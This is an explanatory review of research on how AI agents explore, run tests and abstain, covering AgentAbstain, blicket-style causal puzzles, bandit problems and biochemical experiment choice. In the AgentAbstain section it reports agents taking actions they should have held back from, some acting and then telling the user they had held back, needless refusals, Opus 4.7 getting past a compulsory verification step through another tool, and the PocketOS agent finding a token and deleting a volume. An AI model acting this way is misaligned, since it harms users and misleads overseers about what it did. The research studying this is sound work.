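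About half the pairs ask the agent to take an action that changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest ask only for a report. For actions, a program checks whether the agent carried out the critical action, GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message was a refusal, and the two results must agree. For reports, only GPT-5.4's judgment is used. A pipeline of models generated all the tasks, but three people who reviewed a sample of 100 pairs rated between 94 and 98 of them well designed.

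### Acting wrongly and refusing needlessly

The 17 models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1 per cent of those where they should have abstained. They passed both tasks in 45.7 per cent of pairs. The median model failed to abstain on 41 per cent of the altered versions of tasks it could do in their ordinary form.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, 59.5 and 59.4 per cent, but they made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5 per cent of the tasks that called for action and abstained correctly on 65.4 per cent of those that called for abstaining. Opus 4.7 acted correctly on 76.5 per cent and abstained correctly on 79.0 per cent, and was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong action is than a needless refusal, and the benchmark weights the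 two errors equally. Liu and colleagues did not test Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident.

Models abstained properly in 59.9 per cent of the runs where they should have. In 17.8 per cent they took no critical action but did not clearly refuse either, which does no direct harm but leaves the user uninformed. In 19.7 per cent they went ahead, and in the remaining 2.6 per cent they acted and then told the user that they had held back. GPT-5.1 made this last mistake in about one in ten of the relevant tasks that involved changing something.

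Models needlessly refused at most 19.4 per cent of the tasks on which they should have acted. They failed 19.4 per cent of those tasks in total, but that figure includes runs in which they tried and did not finish the job.

Some agents acted before checking for problems. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book a new one, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction, leaving the user without a flight. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

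More often, the agents had the evidence and did not use it. Among failures in which the reason to hold back emerged during the task, 74 per cent came after a tool had shown it to the agent. More investigation would not by itself have prevented these failures. They resemble the AGNI runs in which agents noticed something odd but never worked out what it meant. Opus 4.7 got around a compulsory verification step by using a different tool, much as the PocketOS agent got around its lack of access by finding a token.

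Agents were not noticeably more careful when their actions could do harm. The judge classed 63.0 per cent of final messages as refusals when the altered task involved changing something, and 62.0 per cent when it asked only for a report. An agent that weighed the value of information should generally need to be more certain before taking an irreversible action than before writing a summary. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different tasks and not every change is irreversible.

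Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to do tasks. Within each model, passing the half of a pair that requires acting had a slightly negative correlation with passing the half that requires abstaining, averaging −0.10. But an agent that strongly tends to act will pass the first half and fail the second, so this correlation partly measures willingness to act rather than skill alone. The comparison between generations is more useful because it indicates that developers can improve restraint, but that restraint does not automatically improve with task performance. Later Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families improved at acting and got worse at abstaining.

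### Credit for looking first

AgentAbstain gives indirect credit for investigation. Its 541 tools include 246 that look things up and 119 that validate something, and an agent can use these any number of times without penalty. Only tools that change something can count as critical actions. When the reason for stopping is hidden in the environment, the two halves of the pair look identical at first, so an agent has to investigate to pass both reliably.

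But the score depends only on how the run ends. An agent that finds the decisive record with one query gets the same credit as one that reads everything, and an agent that acts without looking gets full credit on the half where acting is right. Like AdaExploreBench, AgentAbstain cannot show whether an agent knows when a check is worth making. Its division of tools is also too coarse to capture every safe experiment. Detaching a volume and deleting it both change something, but only detaching is easy to undo.

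The correct response to every altered task is to refuse or ask, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can investigate a doubt, resolve it and then finish the job. That was probably the best course at PocketOS, where the agent could have checked the volume, left it alone and looked for the real cause of the mismatch. A third version of each task, with a problem that the agent can resolve by checking, would test this.

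A concurrent study, *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), also measures how quickly agents stop. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts an online shopping simulation, Terminal-Bench and AbstentionBench so that some tasks become impossible, because of either the instruction or something missing from the environment. Speed is a useful measure when an agent keeps searching for a product that the shop does not sell. But it could mislead if the quickest agent to stop gave up before making the check that would have found the product.

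Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, argue that evaluations of autonomous agents should include how well they abstain. In related work that Liu and colleagues summarise, the two researchers propose a checkpoint before each tool call. It blocks the call if the task is underspecified, if the agent has not verified something it needs to know, or if the agent lacks authority. The agent must then ask for clarification, run a limited check or hand the decision to a person. At PocketOS, such a checkpoint should have blocked the deletion for two reasons. Nobody had established which environment the volume served, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Verifying the volume would have settled only the first issue, and the agent would still have needed Crane's permission.

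## Choosing which test to run: the Nexiom machine

A checkpoint can force an agent to run a test, but the agent still has to choose one that will answer its question. AdaExploreBench did not directly measure how well agents make that choice. The puzzle in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* is small enough that a reader can list every hypothesis and calculate how informative each test would be.

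The learner has four objects and a machine. Some of the objects, which the researchers call Nexioms, can switch the machine on, and the others do nothing. The machine follows either an "any one" (disjunctive) rule, under which a single Nexiom is enough, or an "all together" (conjunctive) rule, under which every Nexiom must be on it. The learner can test any combination of objects, see whether the machine comes on, and stop when ready to name the Nexioms and the rule. The puzzle is a version of the "blicket detector", which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. The new name makes it harder for the learner to rely on knowledge of the older studies.

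### Calculating the best test

Suppose the learner knows that exactly two of the four objects A, B, C and D are Nexioms. Six possible pairs and two possible rules give 12 equally likely hypotheses, or log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits of uncertainty. Each hypothesis fully determines the result of every test, so a test's expected information gain equals the learner's uncertainty about its result. If p is the chance that the machine comes on, the gain is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

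| Objects on the machine | "Any one" hypotheses that predict "on" | "All together" hypotheses that predict "on" | Chance of "on" | Expected gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3/12 | 0.81 |
| Two | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6/12 | 1 |
| Three | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 9/12 | 0.81 |
| Four | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 12/12 | 0 |

The best first test is therefore any two objects. Suppose the learner tests A and B, and the machine comes on. Six hypotheses remain: "all together" with A and B, and "any one" with every pair except C and D. Adding C would give the learner no information, because the machine would stay on under all six. Testing C alone would give 0.92 bits on average, while testing A alone would give a full bit, because the machine would be on under three of the hypotheses and off under the other three.

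If A alone switches the machine on, the rule is "any one" and the second Nexiom is B, C or D. The learner tests B, and then C if necessary. If A alone does nothing, either A and B work only together, or B and one of C and D each work alone. Testing B alone shows which. If B switches the machine on, testing C shows whether the other Nexiom is C or D. If the first test had left the machine off, the best second test would have been to add a third object, which also splits the remaining hypotheses into two groups of three.

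This plan always finishes in three or four tests. No plan can guarantee the answer in fewer than four, because three on-or-off results can distinguish at most eight hypotheses.

The real task is harder because the learner does not know how many Nexioms there are. The researchers count 32 hypotheses, one for each of the 16 possible sets of objects under each rule, or 5 bits of uncertainty. A test of two objects is still the best first choice and gives 1 bit, but no plan can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests. The count of 32 is slightly too high, since the two rules are identical when there is only one Nexiom. It may also be too low for people, who learned only after testing that there were just two possible rules and could have been considering others.

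### How people and models did

The study recruited 306 adults. Of these, 102 chose their own tests, half under each rule. Six language models also chose their own tests, in 24 trials under each rule. To succeed, a person or model had to name both the exact set of Nexioms and the rule.

| Learner | Correct, "any one" | Correct, "all together" | Tests per success, "all together" |
|---|---|---|---|
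| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. It came out in August 2025 and o4-mini came out in April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Each model was tested on the same six pairs of Nexioms four times under each rule, with its randomness setting at zero, so the trials are also less varied than they look.

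The researchers conclude that even strong models generally remain below "top human" performance under the "all together" rule. But they define top humans as participants who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's 22 successful trials would also be perfect if selected the same way. All 34 successful adults fit the definition, yet the group has only six members, so there must have been some further selection. Those six averaged 8.5 tests, fewer than GPT-5. DeepSeek-reasoner and o4-mini used even fewer when they succeeded, but they succeeded in at most a third of their trials.

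Stopping too early may explain some of the human failures. Adults averaged 9.6 tests under the "all together" rule, and those who succeeded averaged 11.2, which implies that the 17 who failed averaged only about six.

### Why "all together" rules are harder to find

The researchers attribute the gap between the two rules to the evidence each provides. Under "any one", an object that switches the machine on by itself is immediately identifiable as a Nexiom. Under "all together", seeing A and B switch the machine on together doesn't show whether A alone, B alone or both were responsible.

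This is true of a learner who starts with single objects, but the rule itself is no harder. In the simplified version, testing objects one at a time solves an "any one" rule in two or three tests. Under "all together", those tests all leave the machine off, so the learner still has six hypotheses after trying all four objects. The learner could instead start with all four objects on the machine and remove one at a time, putting each back before removing the next. Under "all together", the machine goes off whenever a Nexiom is missing, so this method also needs only two or three tests. Any plan for one rule can be turned into an equally fast plan for the other by testing, at each step, the objects that the original plan would have left out.

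A calculation in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, by GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), is consistent with this. Their program, which always takes the action with the highest expected information gain, needed a similar number of actions under both rules. The difficulty therefore comes from which tests learners choose and what they expect to find. In the Nexiom study, the average adult began by testing single objects and moved only gradually to pairs, while the six top performers switched quickly to combinations.

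### A bias towards "any one" rules

GX-Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on a text version of the blicket detector. Each trial had four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and the agent could take up to 32 steps, each usually adding or removing one object. All the models did worse with eight objects than with four, and systematically worse under "all together" rules. The researchers' information-seeking program identified every blicket in every trial.

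The quality of the tests mattered more than their number. Across combinations of model, prompt and rule, an agent's accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the information it had gained, but only 0.33 with the number of different combinations it had tried. Agents that took more steps before stopping tended to do worse. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes eliminated hypotheses more slowly than a program that moved objects at random.

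GX-Chen and colleagues repeated an experiment that psychologists had run with adults and four-year-olds, to separate the models' expectations from their choice of test. Each model first read a demonstration in which a machine clearly needed two objects, then read about three new objects on the same machine. A did nothing alone, A and C together switched the machine on, and nobody tried C alone. Either C was enough or both were necessary, and the demonstration favoured the second explanation. Four-year-olds tended to follow that evidence and call A a blicket. Most of the models, like the adults, still leaned towards the "any one" explanation, in which C was enough.

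One of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers shows how such an expectation can make a test look unnecessary. The blickets were objects 5 and 7, and both had to be on the machine to turn on the light. According to the model's summary of the evidence, objects 1 to 7 went onto the machine in order, and the light came on when object 7 was added. Removing object 7 turned the light off, and putting it back turned the light on again. The model answered that object 7 was the only blicket. Removing object 5 while leaving object 7 in place would have shown that this was wrong, but a learner who already believes that one object is enough has little reason to try it.

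GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by making the model write down its hypotheses. The model wrote up to 96 different rules as short computer programs, and the scaffold treated them all as equally likely. The model then chose actions that would eliminate as many rules as possible, and the scaffold ran the programs to check which still fitted the results. With enough hypotheses, the gap between the two kinds of rule disappeared. This method corrects a poor prior, but it can only find a rule the model can write down.

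Models also favour tests that should confirm their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in which a person sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and proposes other sets of three to work out the rule. In all 11 model configurations, the proposed numbers fitted the model's current guess more often than they broke it. On a version of the blicket detector, models that more often tested cases their guess ruled out also tended to solve more puzzles.

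Telling Qwen3-32B to pick a feature of its previous test and try the opposite raised its success on the blicket puzzles from 57 to 86 per cent when it could reason first, but lowered it from 64 to 56 per cent when it could not. Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models on tests that the models had produced under this instruction in the number game. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance on the blicket detector without the instruction, though they did not do as well as models that received the instruction but had not been fine-tuned.

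However, a test can be informative even if the learner expects it to succeed. In the worked example, a learner who thinks that A and B each work alone will expect A to switch the machine on, yet testing A is the best second move. Jhaveri and colleagues would count this as a confirming test. They acknowledge a related objection from psychology, that a confirming test can refute a guess that is too broad. Expected information gain is a better measure when the learner can list the hypotheses.

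### Choosing tests and watching them

People seem to learn more when they choose the tests. In the Nexiom study, another 102 adults each watched the tests that one participant had chosen, along with the results, so both had the same evidence. Under the "all together" rule, 69 per cent of those who chose their tests named the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched. Those who chose also picked the right rule more often (82 per cent compared with 69 per cent), but with 51 people in each group, a difference that size could be due to chance.

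A third group of 102 people proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Under the "all together" rule, 12 per cent named the right objects, compared with the 17 per cent expected from picking a pair at random, and 57 per cent picked the right rule. They were much worse at naming the objects than the people who only watched, although the paper's introduction says the two groups did equally poorly. The researchers conclude that people benefit from active learning only if they see the results of the tests they chose.

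Confusion is another possible explanation. Someone who proposes testing A and B, then sees the result of a different test, may mix up the two and credit the result to the wrong objects. The 12 per cent may therefore partly reflect a difficulty that the experiment created. The comparison with people who only watched is better evidence that choosing helps.

The researchers also write that language models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions". Their experiments cannot establish this, because the models always chose their own tests and no group only watched. The results show that choosing their own tests is not enough for most models to succeed, but some of those models might have done even worse with tests chosen by someone else.

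GX-Chen and colleagues made the closest comparison. They gave several models the same records of tests and asked which objects were blickets. The records came from GPT-4o, the information-seeking program, random actions, and a program that favoured the objects it had moved least. With eight objects and an "all together" rule, every model answered better from the information-seeking program's record than from GPT-4o's, so poor tests had caused some of the failures.

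But most models made mistakes even when given the best record, which left only one possible answer. GPT-4o still did worse under "all together" rules than under "any one" rules. DeepSeek-R1, the exception, was nearly perfect when it had good evidence but sometimes worse than random at collecting it, the pattern Wang and colleagues describe in AdaExploreBench. The other models were weak at both collecting evidence and using it.

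This comparison varies both who chose the tests and how good the tests were, so it does not settle whether models benefit from choosing tests themselves. Researchers could check this by giving a model either its own record or an equally informative one from another run. The difference might be small, because the model would read either record as text.

### When the machine itself changes

By late 2025, the ordinary machine was no longer difficult for a strong model. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved it every time with no special scaffold. The instructions named the two possible rules and allowed at least 50 actions, so the model's success does not show that it chose its tests efficiently.

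The rule then changed without notice after the machine had come on a set number of times. In the hardest version, the machine first needed A and B together, and later C, D and E together. One agent had only the task description. A second also had a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify the answer. A third had the same plan plus monitors, in which a smaller model checked for signs that a rule had stopped working. If it found any, the scaffold told the agent that the rule seemed to have changed and added a stage for investigating this.

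| Agent (50 runs each) | Correct in all runs, % | Correct after switching the machine on again under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 70 | 22 of 30 |
| With a plan | 68 | 31 of 33 |
| With a plan and monitors | 90 | 41 of 43 |

The plan helped agents work out the new rule. In all eight of its errors in the last column, the first agent named all five objects. The machine does come on with all five on it, but the agent could have found the three necessary ones by removing the others one at a time.

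The planned agent still did poorly overall because in 14 of its 50 runs it answered without ever switching the machine on again after the change. The monitors reduced that to three runs. Alderete and colleagues say the agents in such runs had seen no evidence of the new rule. But they classified runs by how many times the machine had come on, so some of these agents may have seen the old combination fail and given the old answer anyway. Some probably did, because the monitor responds to that kind of failure.

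The designers had thought of the missing hypothesis in advance and written a monitor for it, although Alderete and colleagues present the monitors as a way for agents to expand their hypothesis space. The scaffold helped less with other surprises. When the right objects switched the machine on only 70 per cent of the time, the three agents scored between 73 and 77 per cent. A monitor for unreliable machines fired in 77 per cent of those runs, but the agents still could not tell a Nexiom-like object that had failed to work from one that would never work. When the order of the objects mattered, the full scaffold solved 30 per cent of puzzles and the plain agent 20 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

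Young children seem to run tests that could reveal such surprises. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five experiment with a blicket detector and three objects. Each group averaged between 9 and 15 tests per child, but the children tried only about four or five of the seven possible combinations. They often repeated a combination with the objects in a different order. A repeat gives 0 bits of information if the rule is fixed and depends only on which objects are present. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children may have been considering possibilities missing from the researchers' list.

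## Meaning to explore and exploring: biochemical experiments and repeated choices

In the Nexiom puzzle, a test brought information but no reward. In many tasks the same action brings both, so an agent has to balance learning against getting reward. The simplest version is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know, and each choice reveals one reward from the chosen option only. The agent exploits when it picks the option that looks best so far, and explores when it picks another in case that one is better. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than if it had always chosen the best option.

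### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Suppose an agent can send each question to one of two peers. Peer A is right 60 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent, but the agent does not know this. If it tries each peer once and then always picks the one with the better record, it can get stuck with B. There is a 20 per cent chance that A fails its first question and B succeeds. A's recorded success rate is then zero and B's will always be higher, so the agent will never ask A again.

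The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, prevents this by adding a bonus to the average payoff of options that the agent has rarely tried:

score = average payoff + c √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of choices the agent has made so far, n is the number of times it has chosen this option, and c controls how much it explores. The agent always picks the option with the highest score. The table shows three consecutive choices with c set to 1.

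| Choices so far | A's record | A's score | B's record | B's score | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 of 16 | 1.06 | 2 of 4 | 1.37 | B |
| 21 | 10 of 16 | 1.06 | 2 of 5 | 1.18 | B |
| 22 | 10 of 16 | 1.06 | 2 of 6 | 1.05 | A |

The agent asks B twice more, even though A has the better record. B gets both questions wrong, and the agent returns to A. It will eventually try B again, because ln t keeps growing while B's n stays the same. Thompson sampling, a common alternative, randomly draws a plausible average for each option from the agent's posterior and picks the option with the highest draw.

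### From GPT-4 to newer models

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five buttons in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). One button paid out 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent. In more than 60 per cent of its 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never went back to it.

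The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's record, and an instruction to reason step by step. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the summary with a raw list of past results, the share of runs in which GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half rose from 3 to 12 per cent. Two other prompts kept GPT-4 from abandoning the best button, but only because it kept choosing all five buttons about equally often.

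Some newer models handle a plain bandit problem well. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) offered models three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, and measured regret on a scale from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. With random strings as labels, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored about 0.15, the same as UCB. But these payoffs had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best one.

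When Austin and colleagues labeled the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to at least 0.71 in all three scenarios, while Gemini's never exceeded 0.27. Qwen was guessing from the names, even though trying each option once would have exposed the mistake.

Recent models also differ in how often they repeat a test. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), which gave models noisy measurements, repeats made up 94 per cent of the tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44 per cent of those by GPT-6.1 Sol and 14 per cent of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Some repetition is sensible when results are noisy, but only 6 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tests were new.

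### Committing too early

A bandit problem has only a few options. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on much larger spaces, each containing traps that look good early on, and limits the number of queries. In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, it follows branching paths, some of which score well at first and then level off, while others start low and end high. In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 on-off switches and is told how many of 120 hidden conditions they meet. Of the 120, 80 are copies of a single condition on four switches.

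For each task, the researchers also wrote a short program as a baseline. The HillSearch baseline spreads 80 per cent of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point it has found. The scores below are shares of the highest possible reward.

| Task and model | 36 queries | 48 queries | Four separate runs of 12 queries, best result | Baseline program, 48 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
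| HillSearch, GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| HillSearch, GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch, GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| TreeSearch, GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| MaxSatSearch, GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| MaxSatSearch, GPT-5-mini | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Twelve extra queries helped in some cases but not in others. JafariRaviz and colleagues examined failed runs by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it had settled on an early choice and stayed near it. In HillSearch it kept querying points around a low hill, and in TreeSearch it entered one branch and followed it to the end.

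Splitting the 48 queries among four separate runs raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.63 to 0.94. This should not help an ideal agent, because one long run could make all the queries that the four short runs make. It helps when an agent wastes the later part of a long run. If q(x) is the chance of success with a budget of x, splitting the budget into p runs is better when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))ᵖ > q(x)

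For example, suppose a run of 48 queries succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Four runs of 12, each starting afresh, also use 48 queries, but at least one of them will succeed 59 per cent of the time.

Replacing Qwen2.5-7B's history with a summary every eight queries also helped, raising its HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62. But the summary also listed the gaps the model had not explored and included a question about whether it was stuck near a low hill, so the gain may come from that advice rather than the shorter history.

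GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. More reasoning might have helped it, although raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning to medium lowered its HillSearch score from 0.77 to 0.58. The researchers designed the traps to penalize early commitment, and the HillSearch program's wide first sweep is well suited to finding a narrow peak. The results therefore show that models fall into such traps, but not that they search badly in general.

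### Locking onto one peer

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, ran the two-peer problem with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, giving each model 30 runs of 50 rounds. In every round the model received a record of how often it had queried each peer and how often that peer had been right, along with a reminder that a peer with few attempts "may be underexplored".

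In most runs the models chose one peer almost every time, and that peer was often B, the worse one. UCB mostly favoured A while still trying B. Some wrong conclusions are unavoidable with peers this similar, since even an agent that asked each peer 25 times would find B ahead roughly a quarter of the time. But the models settled on one peer within the first few rounds. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two. Qwen sometimes stayed with A even when A was right only 10 per cent of the time.

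Choi and colleagues tested whether Qwen had trouble choosing a strategy or carrying it out. They used a version of the task in which one peer was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen mostly chose the worse peer in the last ten rounds of 50 per cent of runs, the same rate as if it had picked a peer at random at the start and kept it. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this to 23.3 per cent, and having a calculator supply the scores as well reduced it to zero. So Qwen would follow a good exploration strategy if a calculator did the arithmetic.

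In a larger experiment, GPT-5 could consult any of several models on difficult science questions. It chose Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, in 294 of 297 interactions. When Choi and colleagues instead gave ten agents different pieces of the evidence needed to answer a question, agents that chose whom to consult did worse than agents that consulted each other at random.

### Choosing biochemical experiments

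Scientists usually have far more possible experiments than they can run, and knowledge of the field should help them choose. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 choose experiments. They used seven datasets covering proteins, chemical reactions, short peptides that clump together, molecules for solar cells, and metal catalysts. The outcomes were already recorded, so running an "experiment" meant looking up its result.

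In one dataset, the aim is to find the reaction conditions that give the highest yield. The choices are 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, which makes 1,728 combinations. The model picks five combinations, receives their yields, and repeats this for ten rounds. The other datasets also have ten rounds, with 30 to 100 experiments in total and between 301 and 159,129 candidates.

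The researchers compared the models with statistical methods that predict the result of every untested candidate and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Their version of UCB adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction and picks the candidates with the highest totals. Thompson sampling and a rule called expected improvement also take uncertainty into account, while a greedy method uses the prediction alone. "Directed evolution" makes no predictions and randomly changes one component of the best candidate so far.

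No version of the language models clearly beat the average statistical method across all the datasets. When given full chemical names, the models beat even the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and the peptides, but their prior knowledge sometimes led to worse choices. The best ligand for the reaction above is the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose it in 5.6 per cent of its selections when given the real names, and in 48.5 per cent when the researchers disguised the chemicals as unrelated things such as cars and trees. With the real names it mostly chose X-Phos, which is much better known, even though its reasoning often described CgMe-PPh as a possible "high-value exploration target".

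### Saying "explore" and exploring

Akke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the reasoning that the models wrote before each choice and list the hypotheses in it. The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of these reasoning traces, for instance by proposing to try an option because it was untested. They usually followed through, as 94 per cent of the 26,920 exploratory hypotheses named at least one option that appeared in the next set of experiments.

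The researchers measured actual exploration in three ways, each compared with picking untested candidates at random.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Novelty | The share of an experiment's components that differ from the most similar earlier experiment |
| Rarity | How seldom its components have appeared in earlier experiments |
| Coverage gain | The increase in the share of all available options that the model has tried at least once |

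GPT-5-mini also scored each trace from 0 to 1 for intent to explore. After adjusting for exploration being easier in early rounds, the researchers found that this score did not correlate with novelty or rarity and correlated only weakly with coverage gain.

These findings are compatible with the 94 per cent because they measure different things. Suppose a model writes that p-xylene is an untested solvent worth exploring, then proposes it with the same base, ligand, temperature and concentration as its best experiment so far. The model has acted on its intention, but four of the five components are unchanged, so the experiment's novelty is at most 0.2. A trace can contain many such proposals while the experiments all stay close to what the model has already tried.

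The 94 per cent figure is also lenient. A hypothesis counts as acted on if any option it names appears anywhere in the next set, which can easily happen by chance when there are only three temperatures. Better evidence that the models' intentions influenced their choices is that they chose roughly 65 to 90 per cent of the options they wanted to explore and only about 10 to 25 per cent of those they wanted to avoid.

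Another analysis estimated how each candidate's predicted result and uncertainty affected its chance of selection. When two candidates had the same predicted result but one's uncertainty was a standard deviation higher, a reasoning model was only about a twentieth as likely to choose the more uncertain one, whereas UCB would prefer it. This is the main evidence that the models' experiments yielded little information, but Akke and colleagues did not calculate expected information gain.

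They call the problem a gap in competence, in which the models aim to explore but cannot identify the informative experiments. The models may instead be aiming for a more modest kind of exploration. Changing one component at a time is a standard way to find out what that component does, and a chemist who planned and ran such a test would have done what they intended. But it is a poor way to search when the best result depends on an unusual combination. The intention score is also imprecise, since its correlation with the number of exploratory hypotheses in the same trace was only 0.24, and imprecision pushes any correlation towards zero.

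### What reasoning, tools and a missing history changed

More reasoning often helped agents notice altered environments, but here it did not increase exploration. With reasoning switched on, models proposed candidates even closer to their earlier experiments than with it off. Instructing models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty did not significantly change novelty, rarity or coverage gain.

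Akke and colleagues then gave the models a tool that ran the statistical methods for them. With the tool, the models' treatment of uncertainty moved about halfway towards that of the methods designed to seek it, and their stated intentions now correlated with all three measures of exploration. The tool did not reliably improve their results. An agent could consult UCB through it and still choose candidates close to its earlier ones.

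The researchers suspected that the list of past experiments in the prompt was holding the models back, so they removed it. The agent could then learn from past results only through the tool. It treated uncertainty much as Thompson sampling does, and its exploration matched its intentions more closely. Separate runs with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 confirmed that these changes came from removing the list, not from a change the researchers had made to the tool at the same time.

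They conclude that removing the history "removes the failure mode", but the novelty scores do not support such a strong claim. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, novelty started about 0.3 below random choice and rose by about 0.05, while UCB was only about 0.15 below random choice. Removing the history also made no clear difference to the quality of the agents' discoveries. An agent that cannot see any data has to rely more on the tool, so some of the extra exploration may come from the statistical method rather than the agent.

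The models stayed close to their earlier experiments even though they reacted strongly to the results. A rational agent cannot predict which way the next result will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would have moved them already. On average, its beliefs should therefore move only as much as its uncertainty falls. If an agent's confidence in a solvent goes from 50 per cent to 90 and back to 50, its beliefs have moved a long way but it is no more certain than before. An agent that does this regularly is overreacting. By this standard, all five models overreacted, and their beliefs moved most after the first set of results. The models that settled on one peer may have made the same mistake by treating a few early answers as conclusive.

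### What counts as curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents lack something more basic than skill at picking experiments. A model's weights stay fixed while it works. Developers can vary its behaviour by raising its randomness setting, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having it search a tree of ideas. These methods don't improve a model of how the environment works, so Amayuelas and colleagues call them stochastic exploration and want to reserve "curiosity" for something more demanding.

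They illustrate the difference with an agent studying a new material. A stochastic explorer generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and records the failures. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses and runs whichever experiment should best tell them apart, much as in Bayesian experimental design.

Their definition has four requirements. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes during the task, choose actions partly for how much they should improve the predictions, and keep the improvement after the observations are no longer in the text it can see. An agent that also decides for itself what is worth investigating counts as "open-ended". Their definition is much stricter than the "environmental curiosity" of Engländer and colleagues, which only requires an agent to investigate relevant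 surprises.

The emphasis on improvement comes from older research on machines that learn by trial and error. Researchers first rewarded these machines for encountering surprises, but such a machine could watch television static forever, because it would never learn to predict the next image. Rewarding machines for improving their predictions avoids this problem.

Amayuelas and colleagues also propose behavioural tests for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. To show that it acts to learn, an agent should prefer the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. The biochemical study comes close to this test, and its models did the opposite and avoided uncertain candidates even when the predicted results were equal.

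Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model may satisfy their first two requirements by learning during a task, as results accumulate in its prompt and its predictions improve. But they argue that the model still does not choose its actions for what they will teach it, and that it loses the improvement when the text is gone. Agents with tools run commands and respond to the output, which some might call investigating, but the researchers argue that interacting with an environment does not guarantee learning to predict it. Reinforcement learning does change a model's weights, but they say it usually does so before deployment, so it cannot help the model revise its predictions in response to what it has just seen.

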